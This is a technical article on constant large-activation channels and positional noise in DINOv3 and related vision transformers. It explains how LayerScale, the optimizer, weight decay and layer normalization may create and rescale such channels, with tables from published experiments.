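Each selected direction then has a typical variance on noise. In the two-channel example, multiplying the component by 0.1 instead of removing it would turn (10, 5) into (4.6, −2.2).

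Their main test is object discovery, in which an algorithm groups patches by cosine similarity and draws a box around one object. The box counts as correct if its overlap with a true box is at least half of their combined area. The results on VOC07, in percent of images, were:

| Treatment of the keys | DINOv2, base | DINOv3, base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 42.5 |
| Shrink the directions found with white noise | 65.4 | 68.1 |
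| Shrink the directions found with a plain grey image | 66.1 | 60.4 |
| Shrink as many random directions | 39.9 | 42.6 |
| Remove as many leading directions of natural images | 30.1 | 59.1 |

Shrinking the directions brings DINOv3 almost level with the original DINO, which has only a faint positional pattern and scores 68.7%. Shrinking random directions gave no gain, so the improvement depends on which directions are shrunk. The grey image worked less well for DINOv3, probably because a grey image has no random variation to compare with. More than 250 directions passed the test for spatial correlation, and some of them probably contain useful information about real images.

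In the reverse experiment, Lin and colleagues added DINOv3's noise pattern to the keys of the original DINO, in about the proportion found in DINOv3, and object discovery fell to DINOv3's level. Adding the pattern with its positions shuffled lowered performance just as much. The harm therefore comes from the large share of variation unrelated to the objects, and the pattern's shape hardly matters.

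The gains were smaller for the output tokens, which contain the constant channels in the 7B model, than for the keys. There, shrinking raised object discovery from 42.1% to 52.1% in DINOv2 and from 47.5% to 57.8% in DINOv3. Trained linear classifiers did not improve. DINOv3's ImageNet accuracy was 77.2% with and without shrinking, as expected, because shrinking is reversible and a trained classifier can compensate for it.

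Registers only partly solve this problem. In the small, base and large DINOv2 models, the recurring share of the noise response was 0.75 to 0.78 without registers and 0.54 to 0.58 with them. Registers raised object discovery in the base model only from 47.7% to 49.0%. DINOv3, which was trained with registers, has the strongest positional pattern of all the models tested.

| Signal | Which tokens | Which channels | Does the value depend on position? | Do registers remove it? |
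|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant channels | All patches; no published figures for CLS and registers | A few fixed channels | Large at every position; smaller differences not measured | No |
| Massive activations and high-norm patches | A few, often in plain background | Extreme values in a few fixed channels | No; the affected patches change with the image | From the patches, yes; the large values move to a register |
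| Positional components | All patches | A few directions, each spread over many channels | Yes | No, though the pattern is weaker in DINOv2 with registers |

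## How LayerScale can write a constant into a channel

DINOv3's constant channels are large in every patch and grow with depth, so whatever produces them must act on all tokens alike, probably in many blocks. LayerScale, the learned per-channel multiplier on each branch's output, does both. But it can only enlarge a constant that the branch already produces.

### Splitting a branch's output

Take one branch and one channel c. Before LayerScale, the branch produces a number y_c for every patch of every image. Let m_c be the average of these numbers, and let r_c be the remainder, which averages zero and contains everything that depends on the image or the position. The stream then changes to

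x_next,c = x_c + γ_c m_c + γ_c r_c

The term γ_c m_c is the same for every patch of every image. Each of DINOv3's 80 branches has its own γ_c, m_c and r_c, and the value at the output is

x_final,c = x_start,c + Σ γ_c m_c + Σ γ_c r_c

with both sums running over the 80 branches. This is only bookkeeping, so it holds for any trained network with LayerScale.

LayerScale multiplies the constant and varying parts of a branch's output by the same factor, γ. Suppose the output in some channel averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1. With γ = 0.1 the branch writes 0.2 ± 0.1, and with γ = 10 it writes 20 ± 10. The average is twice the standard deviation in both cases. A large γ can therefore make a channel large compared with other channels, but it can't make the channel more constant. That requires either that the branch's own output is nearly constant, or that many writes add up so that their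 average grows faster than their standard deviation.

### Where the average comes from

Each branch ends in a linear layer, y = Wh + β, and the bias β goes into m unchanged. Keras' *DINOV3Backbone model* lists separate options for biases on the attention output and in the MLP, both on by default. A nonzero bias on the value vectors would also reach every token in full, because attention weights sum to one, but Hugging Face's notes on the converted DINOv3 weights give the original query, key and value biases as zero.

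Layer normalization adds a learned offset b to every token before the attention or MLP branch processes it. In the attention branch, the value matrix W_v maps this offset to W_v b, which is part of every token's value vector. Any weighted average of the value vectors contains W_v b in full, so the branch's output for every token includes W_o W_v b, where W_o is the output matrix. In the MLP, the offset shifts the input of every hidden unit. The nonlinearity makes the result harder to express as a formula, but the shift is again present in all tokens.

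The nonlinearity can produce a nonzero average output even without a bias or offset. GELU, the usual choice in vision transformers, passes most of a positive input and suppresses most of a negative one. For normally distributed inputs with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its output averages 1/(2√π), or about 0.28.

The 7B DINOv3 uses SwiGLU, in which each hidden unit multiplies a gate SiLU(u) by a second number v. If u and v are independent and v averages zero, the product averages zero. If u and v are normal with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ, the product averages ρ/2.

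The effect of these averages depends on the output weights. The 7B model has 8,192 hidden units per MLP (Siméoni et al.). Suppose each unit averages 0.2 and has an output weight of 0.01 or −0.01 for channel c. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 0.18 in magnitude, but if all the signs are positive, they add up to 16.4. A large constant could therefore come from this source only if training aligned the weights.

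Attention to fixed tokens is another source of constant signals. If a register's value vector hardly changes between images, every patch that attends to the register receives a share of nearly the same vector through W_o. Value gating adds a similar constant by design.

Once a channel in the stream holds a constant, later branches can also use it as input to produce constants in their own outputs. The patch-embedding layer can add a constant at the start, but only once, and LayerScale does not scale it.

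### Why depth favours the constant

Small constants written into a channel can add up to a large one over 40 blocks. As an invented example, suppose each of the 80 branches writes a constant of 0.5 into a channel, plus an image-dependent part with a standard deviation of 0.5. The constants add up to 80 × 0.5 = 40. If the image-dependent parts are independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation of their sum is 0.5 × √80, or about 4.5.

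| Number of writes | Sum of the constants | Standard deviation of the image-dependent sum | Constant's share of the average squared value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 20 | 10 | 2.2 | 95% |
| 40 | 20 | 3.2 | 98% |
| 80 | 40 | 4.5 | 99% |

No single write adds more to the constant than to the rest of the signal, but by the output the constant is nine times the standard deviation of the rest. In general, this ratio grows with the square root of the number of writes.

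In real networks, the branches' writes are correlated, because later blocks read what earlier ones wrote and often reinforce it. If every pair of image-dependent writes has correlation ρ, the variance of the sum of n writes is 0.25 × (n + n(n − 1)ρ). A correlation of only 0.1 raises the final standard deviation from 4.5 to 13.3, so the constant is three times as large as the standard deviation instead of nine times. With perfect correlation, the standard deviation grows as fast as the constant.

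The example also assumes that all 80 constants have the same sign. With random signs, their sum would have a typical size of about 4.5. Among 4,096 such channels, the largest would reach about 16 or 17 by chance, between five and six times the median. A few channels could therefore stand out somewhat, but their values would hardly count as exceptionally large. For larger values, something in training has to make the branches agree in sign. Siméoni and colleagues observed steady growth with depth, which is consistent with such agreement, but they don't report individual writes.

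Stochastic depth may encourage the network to spread a useful constant over many branches. Siméoni and colleagues trained DINOv3 with a rate of 0.4, so training randomly skips 40% of the branches. Common implementations scale up the remaining branches to keep the average the same. If one branch wrote a constant of 40, the constant would be missing from 40% of training passes. If 80 branches each wrote 0.5, the total would stay near 40, with a standard deviation of about 3.7. No published experiment tests whether stochastic depth affects DINOv3's constant channels.

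Touvron and colleagues provide some evidence that LayerScale spreads contributions to the stream over many branches. In their 36-block networks, they measured the size of each branch's contribution relative to the stream. This ratio was more uniform across depth with LayerScale, and some of the deeper branches contributed less without it. They measured whole vectors, so their results don't separate the constant part from the rest.

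### What the gradient does to γ

Training changes γ_c in proportion to the derivative of the loss L. Let δ_c be the derivative of the loss with respect to channel c of one token, taken just after the branch has written to it. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂γ_c = Σ δ_c y_c = m_c Σ δ_c + Σ δ_c r_c

where the sums run over all tokens in the batch. The term m_c Σ δ_c reflects whether the loss would fall if the channel moved by the same amount in every token. The other term reflects whether a stronger image-dependent signal would help.

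Write S for Σ δ_c. The derivative for the branch's output bias β_c is

∂L/∂β_c = γ_c S

If the branch's output is nearly constant in this channel, r_c is close to zero and ∂L/∂γ_c is close to m_c S. The gradients of both parameters then depend on the same number S, and the rest of the network receives only their combined effect, k = γ_c m_c. The multiplier and the bias therefore act as a single additive offset for the channel, stored as two factors.

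This offset learns at a different speed from an ordinary one. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, an ordinary offset changes by −ηS per step. Here, γ_c changes by −η m_c S and the bias changes m_c by −η γ_c S, so the product changes by about

Δk = −η (m_c² + γ_c²) S

The constant moves five times as fast as an ordinary offset when m = 2 and γ = 1, but only a hundredth as fast when m = 0.1 and γ = 10⁻⁵. It moves faster as its factors grow, so a channel with an early lead tends to extend it. That would fit with there being a few very large channels among thousands of ordinary ones.

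This argument only works if S keeps the same sign for a long time, which means a larger constant must keep lowering the loss. The algebra of LayerScale doesn't guarantee that. Once the constant has reached a useful size, S should fluctuate around zero and growth should stop.

### The tiny starting value, AdamW and weight decay

DINOv3's optimizer is AdamW, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so a parameter whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by about η per step, however small the gradient. The product k moves by about η(|m_c| + |γ_c|) per step. A larger constant still moves faster, but the effect is weaker than under plain gradient descent. For m_c = 2 and γ_c = 1, the factor is three instead of five.

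AdamW also makes the tiny starting value of γ less important. The gradients of all weights inside a branch contain the factor γ, so they are very small when γ is 10⁻⁵, and plain gradient descent would barely change those weights until γ had grown. The gradient of γ itself doesn't contain this factor. AdamW largely evens out this difference in gradient size, and γ can grow quickly.

Siméoni and colleagues raise the learning rate to 0.0004 over the first 100,000 steps and then keep it there. If the increase is linear and the gradient's sign stays the same, γ doubles from 10⁻⁵ in about 70 steps and reaches 1 after about 22,000, ignoring the adjustment for depth described below. The small starting value therefore delays a constant only briefly in a run of a million steps. If the sign is random at each step, γ typically drifts by about 0.4 over the whole run, which is far more than its starting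 value. To reach the tens or hundreds, γ would need updates that consistently move it in one direction.

In the copy of DINOv3's training code on Hugging Face, the learning rate shrinks by a fixed factor for each block further from the output. With 40 blocks and the published factor of 0.98, the last block learns at 98% of the full rate and the first at about 45%. The same scaling applies to γ. This difference might help explain why the constant channels peak at the output, but simple accumulation would also produce that peak.

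Weight decay also influences these constants. At every step, AdamW shrinks each decayed parameter by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay strength. DINOv3 uses a learning rate of 0.0004 and a decay strength of 0.04, so a decayed parameter with no gradient would lose half its value every 43,000 steps. An unneeded constant would soon disappear if all the parameters that produce it decayed.

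The same file on Hugging Face sets weight decay to zero for every parameter whose name contains "gamma" or "norm" or ends in "bias". This exempts LayerScale's multipliers, the output biases, and the gains and offsets of layer normalization. Hugging Face's copy of the DINOv2 code has the same three exemptions. Without weight decay to shrink it, a constant stored in γ and β can persist after it has stopped being useful, but the exemption doesn't make the constant grow.

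The weight matrices do decay, which affects γ indirectly. If the matrix W halves and γ doubles, the image-dependent part of the output stays the same. As decay shrinks W, a larger γ can preserve a useful signal in any channel, so a large γ would not be enough to identify a constant channel.

### The same function without LayerScale

Touvron and colleagues' point that one can fold γ into the preceding weights limits what LayerScale can explain. For an output layer y = Wh + β,

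γ ⊙ (Wh + β) = (diag(γ) W) h + γ ⊙ β

where diag(γ) is the matrix with the multipliers on its diagonal. Suppose the row of W for some channel is (2, −1), its bias is 0.5 and its γ is 10. A layer with the row (20, −10), the bias 5 and no LayerScale produces exactly the same output for every input. If someone folds all the multipliers of DINOv3 into its weights, every activation in the stream stays the same, including the constant channels.

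So LayerScale can't be strictly necessary for such channels, and we can learn little from the size of γ alone. The constant that the rest of the network receives is the product γ_c m_c. A γ of 10 with an m of 0.05 writes 0.5 to every token, as does a γ of 1 with an m of 0.5.

LayerScale could still make constants more likely by changing how training proceeds. If γ were folded into the weights before training, it would no longer be a separate parameter without weight decay, and AdamW would follow a different path. To test how much this path affects accuracy, Touvron and colleagues trained a new network with its multipliers frozen at the final values from an already trained one. At 36 blocks, accuracy was 81.6% with frozen multipliers and 82.9% with learned ones. At 12 blocks, the frozen version was 0.1 points better. In the deeper network, then, letting γ change during training improved accuracy,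 even though the network could represent the same functions without γ. The starting values mattered less, since starting all multipliers at zero gave 82.7% at 36 blocks. These accuracies don't show whether LayerScale leads to constant channels.

Sun and colleagues found channels that were large in many tokens in both MAE and Llama 2, which don't use LayerScale. Neither case matches DINOv3 exactly, but they provide stronger evidence that such channels don't depend on LayerScale.

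In the ViT-5 study, Wang and colleagues replaced LayerScale with post-normalization, which normalizes the stream after each branch has added its output and then multiplies it by a learned vector. Accuracy in the large model was almost identical, at 84.82% with post-normalization and 84.86% with LayerScale. LayerScale multiplies only the branch's new contribution, whereas post-normalization rescales everything the channel has accumulated, including any constant. Measuring channel averages in such a pair of models would show whether the design affects constants even when accuracy is nearly the same.

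### Evidence from diffusion transformers

Diffusion transformers have a multiplier much like LayerScale. Each block computes

z_next = z + α ⊙ D(z)

where D(z) is the block's contribution and α holds one factor per channel. The difference is that γ is fixed after training, while a small network calculates α from the text prompt and the timestep, the current stage of the noise removal.

Gan, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations*, measured the large channels of two such models. They ranked channels by their average size over the patches:

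| Model and channel rank | Average over patches | Variance over patches |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, largest | −44.51 | 0.50 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, 10th largest | −0.18 | 2.36 |
| Flux, largest | 40.66 | 3.99 |
| Flux, second largest | −31.62 | 8.50 |
| Flux, 10th largest | −0.41 | 3.16 |

In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the largest activations were in channel 676 in all four images the team plotted. In Flux, they were in channels 154 and 1446. α peaked in the same channels as the activations. The team hypothesizes that α concentrates the block's output in those channels.

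In a second study from the same group, *Massive Activations Are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found the same match in channel 810 of Stable Diffusion 3. Across 1,000 text prompts, the channel's magnitude stayed near 150. It hardly depended on the text but rose steadily as the timestep approached zero, the end of the noise removal. They concluded that the timestep sets α and that α governs which channels become large.

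The matching peaks are good evidence that a per-channel multiplier is involved, but they don't establish that it is the cause. Neither comparison includes a correlation across channels or an experiment that changes α alone. Varying the timestep doesn't isolate the effect of α, because the timestep also sets the gains and offsets of the layer normalization inside the block. Plots of α beside the stream also don't show how large the block's output was before the multiplication.

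The blocks probably produce a nearly constant value in channel 676 of Stable Diffusion 3.5 before α enlarges it. If α enlarged an ordinary output, it would also enlarge the variation between patches, but this channel varies less than the tenth-largest channel. Its average is about 63 times its standard deviation, and summing 80 independent writes would increase that ratio only about ninefold.

Flux looks more like simple amplification. Its two large channels vary more than the tenth-largest channel, and their averages are about 20 and 11 times their standard deviations. All these figures measure variation between patches and could miss variation between images.

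The correspondence study by Gan and colleagues also included Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose activations were much more evenly distributed. That model has no α of this kind, but its overall architecture, a U-Net, is also different, so the missing α may not be why it lacks large channels.

These results suggest, by analogy, that LayerScale could write a constant into a channel in DINOv3. Its γ is in the same place in the block as α and never changes with the input, so it is, if anything, better suited to writing the same value into every image. But DINOv3 has a different training task and no timestep, and a match between large α and large activations in other models doesn't show that γ peaks in DINOv3's constant channels.

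### How to test the explanation in DINOv3

Siméoni and colleagues' appendix on the constant channels gives no values of γ, so the link with LayerScale remains an inference. The weights are public, so the first tests of this link require no new training.

One would run a varied set of a few thousand images through the 7B model and pick the channels with the largest averages over patches at the output. One would then record the output of each of the 80 branches just before LayerScale and compute m_c and the standard deviation of r_c. The measurements can be checked against the equation for the final value, since the average starting value plus all the products γ_c m_c must equal the measured average at the output, up to rounding.

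Odonnat and colleagues have already released much of the necessary code. They record eight kinds of output in every block of DINOv2 and DINOv3, including those of the attention module and the MLP's last linear layer. Their code averages each output over the patches of an image, which is enough to compute m_c, but measuring the variation between patches would require the individual tokens.

The results could point in several directions:

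| Result in the constant channels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| γ far larger than in other channels, m ordinary | LayerScale enlarges an ordinary average |
| γ ordinary, m far larger than in other channels | The constant arises inside the branches |
| γ and m both ordinary, but γm has the same sign in nearly every branch | Small constants accumulate over depth |
| One or two branches supply most of the sum | A few specific layers write the constant |

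Several of these could be true at once. One could also break m_c down further by getting the output bias and the contribution of the normalization offset in the attention branch directly from the weights. Recording attention separately for patches, the CLS token and the registers would show how much of the rest comes from fixed tokens.

The largest version of DINOv2 would make a useful comparison with DINOv3 because it also has 40 blocks, LayerScale, SwiGLU and the same exemptions from weight decay. If it has no constant channels, those properties are not enough to produce them. Differences in training, such as DINOv3's constant learning rate, could then matter.

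A clear peak of γ in the constant channels would only show where training stored the constant. To test whether LayerScale makes such constants more likely, one would have to train otherwise identical models: one with LayerScale, one without it, one with a single multiplier per branch, and one with weight decay on γ. Each would need a few runs to separate the effect of the design from chance. Smaller models would make this practical, but someone would first have to establish that they develop constant channels at all.

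## How normalization uses and then suppresses the constant

LayerScale and accumulation over many blocks could explain how DINOv3's constants grow, but not why training would keep pushing them in the same direction. Layer normalization may be the reason. It divides each token by its standard deviation. A single very large channel raises that standard deviation and so shrinks all the other channels, even if no later weight uses the large one.

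### One large channel in a token

In this example, a token has 4,096 channels, as in the 7B DINOv3. One channel has an invented value of 192, and the others have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

The token's mean is only about 0.05, so subtracting it changes little. The average squared value is (192² + 4,095)/4,096, or about 10, which makes the standard deviation about 3.2. Dividing by it turns 192 into about 61 and reduces the typical size of the other channels from 1 to 0.32.

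Layer normalization then multiplies each channel by its learned gain. Suppose the gain is 0.01 for the large channel and 1 for the rest. The large channel comes out at 0.61, and its share of the token's squared length falls from 90% to less than 0.1%. The other channels stay at 0.32, because the gains come after the division. The next branch therefore receives almost nothing of the 192, but it receives the other channels at about a third of their usual size.

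Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations*, give the general formula. If A is the size of the large channel and E is the sum of the squares of all the others, the other channels shrink by the factor

ρ = 1 / √(1 + A²/E)

This is exact for RMSNorm, a simpler normalization common in language models, which divides by the root mean square without first subtracting the mean. For layer normalization it is a close approximation when A is large. In the example, E is about 4,096, which gives:

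| Value of the large channel | Standard deviation of the token | Typical size of the other channels after normalization | Large channel's share of the squared length, before gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 2% |
| 64 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 192 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 15.7 | 0.06 | 99.6% |

A large channel noticeably shrinks the others during normalization only when it approaches √4,096 = 64 times their typical size. If DINOv3's constants are ten times the typical value, they have almost no effect on the rest of the token, but at a thousand times they would shrink it to a sixteenth of its size. The squares of large channels add up, so nine channels at 64 times the typical size have the same effect as one at 192 times.

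### What the gains could not do alone

If every token had the same large channel and the same E, normalization would divide them all by the same number. Smaller gains could have the same effect without a large channel, so the constant would add nothing to what the network can compute.

A large constant partly prevents normalization from equalizing tokens that vary in strength. Suppose the ordinary channels have a standard deviation of 1 in one token and 2 in another. Without a large channel, normalization brings both to 1. With a channel at 192 in both tokens, the standard deviations become 0.32 and 0.55. With a channel at 1,000, they become 0.064 and 0.127, which preserves almost the full two-to-one ratio.

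A channel that is only nearly constant can also set a different scale for each token. A rise from 192 to 220 would look minor beside the channel's average, but it would shrink all the other channels in that token by a further 12%.

Cheng and colleagues tested the effect in Wan2.1, a video-generating diffusion transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, where channel 1188 is far larger than the rest. After block 9, they changed this channel in tokens from the first frame and from the edges of later frames. They then measured how much the attention and MLP branches of block 10 added to the stream:

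- Setting the channel to zero raised both contributions to between 1.3 and 1.5 times their normal size.
- Setting it to 2.5 times the largest value found in any token cut the attention contribution to 0.50 and the MLP contribution to 0.52 of normal.
- In tokens from the middle of the later frames, which Cheng and colleagues had left alone, the attention contribution rose by 7% when they erased the channel elsewhere and fell by 11% when they enlarged it. The MLP contribution hardly changed, as one would expect from a branch that processes each token separately.

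So the algebra holds in a working vision transformer. But a large channel would rescale the others whatever the reason it exists, so the experiment can't show that training kept the channel because of this effect.

The channel's natural variation is more suggestive. In the middle of the frame, the channel averages about 19% larger in the first frame than in a typical later one. Early in generation, it is also about 10% larger at the edges of later frames than inside them. Cheng and colleagues trace both differences to the video encoder, which supplies less content in the first frame and at the edges. The model therefore damps its own contributions most in those places.

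### Residual sinks in language models

Qiu, Huang and colleagues from Alibaba's Qwen team make the most detailed case for rescaling in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (January 2026). They coined the term "residual sink" for a fixed channel that stays large in nearly all tokens. Channel 1423 of the language model Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, was large for every input they tried. They propose that such outliers exist to rescale everything else through normalization.

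To test this, they trained many versions of a language model with 2 billion parameters, 28 layers and 2,048 channels on 120 billion tokens of text. Some versions had gated attention, which multiplies the attention output by a learned gate. The gate largely removes massive activations, so the outliers that remain are mainly residual sinks.

| Attention | Change | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
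| Standard | None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Standard | Normalization replaced by DyT | 73 | 2.216 |
| Standard | Activations clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Standard | Activations clipped at 100 or 10 | – | Training diverged |
| Gated | None | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated | Normalization replaced by DyT | 32 | 2.041 |
| Gated | Activations clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated | PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
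| Gated | GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

DyT replaces normalization with γ tanh(αx) + β, which acts on each channel separately, so a large channel can't shrink the others. The outliers nearly vanished, but the loss rose sharply. With standard attention, training converged only at about a ninth of the normal learning rate. With gated attention, adding a gate after DyT lowered the loss to 1.969, which is consistent with the model having lacked a way to set its scale.

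However, DyT changes much more than the outliers, and another way of removing normalization did not hurt performance. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) removed the normalization layers. To compensate, they shrank each branch's contribution and kept attention from concentrating on single tokens, mainly by normalizing the queries and keys. At 1.2 billion parameters, this model and the ordinary one both had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 13.9.

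He and colleagues measured outliers by kurtosis, which is 1 if all channels are equally large and equals the number of channels if only one is nonzero. The token with a channel at 192 would have a kurtosis of about 3,300, out of a maximum of 4,096. In their model, kurtosis stayed at around 20 or below, up to four orders of magnitude lower than in the ordinary model. A model can therefore train well without large channels if its design controls the scale in some other way.

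Clipping the activations at 100 made training diverge with standard attention. With gated attention, even clipping at 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. Qiu and colleagues conclude that both kinds of outlier matter and that disrupting the ones in attention is the main cause of instability. They report one loss per configuration, so the 0.003 increase could be partly chance. The paper's title calls rescaling by outliers essential, but these results support that claim much more strongly for attention than for residual sinks.

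**PreAffine.** This version multiplies the token by a learned vector λ₁ just before normalization:

RMSNorm(λ₁ ⊙ x)

In one channel, λ₁ reached 7.19, so a value of 26.7 in the stream would count as 192 in the denominator. The model could therefore get the same rescaling from a much smaller activation. The largest activation fell from 2,800 to 640, and the loss improved slightly.

The gain after normalization was only 0.06 in the channel where λ₁ was 7.19. Enlarging a channel about sevenfold and then shrinking it about seventeenfold makes sense if the channel's purpose is to raise the normalization denominator, but it would be a strange way to pass on the channel's content. This is the study's best evidence that training makes use of the large value.

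**GatedNorm** uses a small network to compute a number between 0 and 1 for each channel of the normalized token, then multiplies the channel by that number. This lets the model set the scale directly, and the largest activation fell to 430. A simpler gate, with a single number for the whole token, reduced the residual sinks about as much. This supports the hypothesis, since rescaling requires only one number per token.

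The simpler gate left performance close to the baseline, so the benefit of GatedNorm probably comes from controlling each channel separately rather than from reducing outliers. GatedNorm also helped a larger model with 24 billion parameters, raising its average score on 11 benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8.

Replacing SwiGLU, the type of MLP that the 7B DINOv3 also uses, with a version whose gate can't exceed 1 lowered the largest activation from 6,000 to 1,300 but raised the loss from 1.964 to 1.975. When the model also had gated attention and GatedNorm, the bounded version had a slightly lower loss than SwiGLU (1.948 against 1.951). Qiu and colleagues infer that SwiGLU's advantage comes largely from its ability to produce outliers.

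### Tiny gains and the bound

In the language models that relied on residual sinks, the normalization gains in the sink channels were much smaller than the average gain. In one example, the gain was 0.006, compared with an average of 1. In the model where channel 304 held the residual sink, most gains were close to 1, but that channel's gain was unusually small in every layer, with a minimum of 0.004. With GatedNorm, the gain furthest from 1 was 0.73.

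An appendix by Qiu and colleagues shows what such a gain allows. Let r be the large channel's share of the token's length (not of its squared length), and let ε be an upper limit on its gain relative to the largest gain, g_max. Then

RMS of the output ≤ g_max √(1 − r² + ε²r²)

In the example with 192, r² is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, so the output can't exceed 0.32 times the largest gain. As r approaches 1, the limit falls almost to zero. The large channel shrinks the whole output only because its gain is small. If ε were 1, the limit would stay at g_max no matter how large the channel became, because the channel itself would dominate the output.

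The bound assumes a single outlier and shows what a network could do, but it does not establish that any network learns to do it. Qiu and colleagues also say they did not investigate why training needs rescaling.

He and colleagues found that large channels don't depend on learned gains. They appeared with layer normalization, RMSNorm and a version of RMSNorm without learned gains, which had the highest kurtosis of the three. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the weights after the normalization can suppress a channel just as well as a gain can.

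Gains can also enlarge channels. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that many outlier channels emerge at a language model's first normalization. The division by the standard deviation added none of them, so they probably come from the learned parameters.

### The final normalization in DINOv3

Siméoni and colleagues report that DINOv3's final layer normalization also learned to scale its constant channels down substantially, which resembles the tiny gains in the Qwen models. They don't give the values for DINOv3's final normalization or describe the gains of the 80 normalizations inside its blocks.

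A small final gain is weak evidence for rescaling. A huge channel with little information would interfere with anything that reads the normalized output, so training would tend to shrink it however it arose. Small gains inside the blocks would be more informative, because they would show that the attention and MLP branches also barely read the constant. These gains can be checked in the public weights without running the model.

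The small gain also supports the view that these channels contain little useful information. A gain of 0.01 shrinks a channel's variation a hundredfold along with its average. Training could instead have used the learned offset to subtract the constant, 61 in the example, and kept the variation at full strength. But subtraction works well only if the standard deviation is nearly the same for every token. If it varied by 5%, subtraction would leave about 3, which is ten times the typical size of the other channels. The small gain may therefore have been needed to remove the constant, even if it also suppressed some useful variation.

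The learned gains fit only the last layer. When Siméoni and colleagues applied the final normalization to features from earlier layers, performance on some tasks fell. The constants are smaller in earlier layers, and the gains of the other channels may not suit those layers either.

### Rescaling and DINOv3's two interventions

Penalizing the constant channels during DINOv3's training hurt performance, but removing them after training made little difference. Rescaling can explain the harm, because a penalized model would lose the value that sets the scale of its tokens and would need another way to set that scale. A fixed scale should be easy to replace, though, since the gains and LayerScale can each provide one. A lasting drop would make more sense if the constant preserves differences in strength between tokens, or if its small variations adjust each token's scale.

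In the trained model, the expected effect of rescaling depends on whether Siméoni and colleagues removed the channels before or after the final normalization. Removing them after it should have no effect. Removing them just before it makes all the other channels about three times as large in the example, but a classifier can easily adapt if the factor is nearly the same for every patch.

Removing the channel inside the network, however, would give every later branch a larger input. Cheng and colleagues saw contributions rise by 30 to 50% after erasing it at a single point. DINOv3's removal result can't count as evidence for or against rescaling unless we know where the channel was removed.

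A more revealing removal test would be to compute each token's mean and standard deviation with the large channels included, and only then set those channels to zero, so that the rest of the token keeps its usual scale. If performance held up in this test but fell when the channels were also left out of the standard deviation, the network would need them only for scale.

The language-model experiments can't replace such a test because they used RMSNorm, a different training task and a falling learning rate. The separate effect of residual sinks was also tiny in the 2-billion-parameter model. Wan2.1 is a visual model, but it generates video, and its scale also depends on the stage of noise removal.

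### Other reasons training might keep the constant

The constant might serve no purpose and be only a by-product of optimization. In *TWEO*, Liang, Shao and colleagues (2025) argue that extreme activations are a mechanical result of how training shapes the weights. When they fed random numbers to a trained language model with 0.5 billion parameters, it still produced activations above 1,000, whereas an untrained copy stayed below 10 on real text.

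An activation of 880 in a base-sized vision transformer can be traced to a single pattern shared by the two weight matrices of an MLP. The input lines up with a direction that the first matrix stretches, and the second matrix's weights for the output channel line up with the result. Multiplying the three factors gives 18.2 × (−9.18) × (−5.62), or about 938. Including the nonlinearity brings the estimate to 884.

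Neither finding shows that the activations are useless. A learned offset would also appear on random input, and the calculation explains how the MLP produces the value, not why training aligned the weights. Liang and colleagues' training experiments are stronger evidence. They added a penalty to the loss equal to 0.01 times the average of (|activation|/3)⁴ over all blocks. An activation of 1 contributes 0.012 to this average before the division by the number of activations, and one of 192 contributes about 17 million. On ImageNet, the results were:

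| Model | Accuracy without penalty (%) | Accuracy with penalty (%) | Largest activation in training, without | Largest activation in training, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, small | 79.8 | 79.6 | 328 | 36 |
| ViT, base | 81.3 | 81.3 | 1,579 | 38 |
| Swin, tiny | 81.2 | 81.4 | 1,556 | 22 |
| Swin, base | 83.5 | 83.4 | 4,824 | 23 |

Swin is a vision transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image. All of these models reached their usual accuracy without their extreme activations, which seems to contradict the drop in DINOv3.

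The shape of the penalty may account for the difference. An L2 penalty keeps pulling even small values towards zero, while a fourth-power penalty has almost no effect below 3, so a channel under it could settle at a modest level and keep its signal. The models also differ in training and size. Liang and colleagues trained their vision models with labels, and the largest has 88 million parameters, while DINOv3 learned without labels and has 7 billion. Liang and colleagues also recorded only the largest activation, which could belong to one token or to a channel that is large everywhere. Trying the fourth-power penalty on a DINO model would be a good way to test whether DINOv3's drop came from losing the constant or from the L2 penalty.

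The optimizer may also contribute. He et al. found that large channels, or outliers, depend on the large step sizes that Adam-type optimizers can give to individual parameters. An optimizer that accounts for interactions between parameters reduced the outliers without slowing training. In the 24-billion-parameter Qwen model, the outliers grew early in training and then shrank as the learning rate fell. DINOv3 uses AdamW and a constant learning rate, and its constants kept growing. Lowering the learning rate at the end of a run would show whether they shrink too.

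Massive activations in a few tokens can act as learned offsets for attention. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that the first token's activations in the language model Qwen3-4B jump several hundredfold in a single layer, where normalization and the MLP amplify the same few directions. The other tokens begin to attend to the first token in the next layer, and its vector stays nearly the same across inputs and later layers.

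DINOv3's constants grow over many layers and occur in every patch, so they don't fit this pattern well. A vector shared by all tokens also can't direct attention to a particular one. If every key contains the same vector c, then c adds the same number, q·c, to all of a query q's attention scores, and softmax cancels any number added to all scores.

A constant could still affect attention. DINOv3 rotates queries and keys according to position, so a constant could favour certain relative positions. A constant part in every query could also direct all patches to the same registers. Both effects would require the constant to reach the attention branch, which a tiny normalization gain would largely prevent.

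OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS is further evidence against this account. It has a learned offset in its attention, and Qiu and colleagues found that it has no massive activations but still has residual sinks. Likewise, registers removed the high-norm patches from DINOv3 but left the constant channels.

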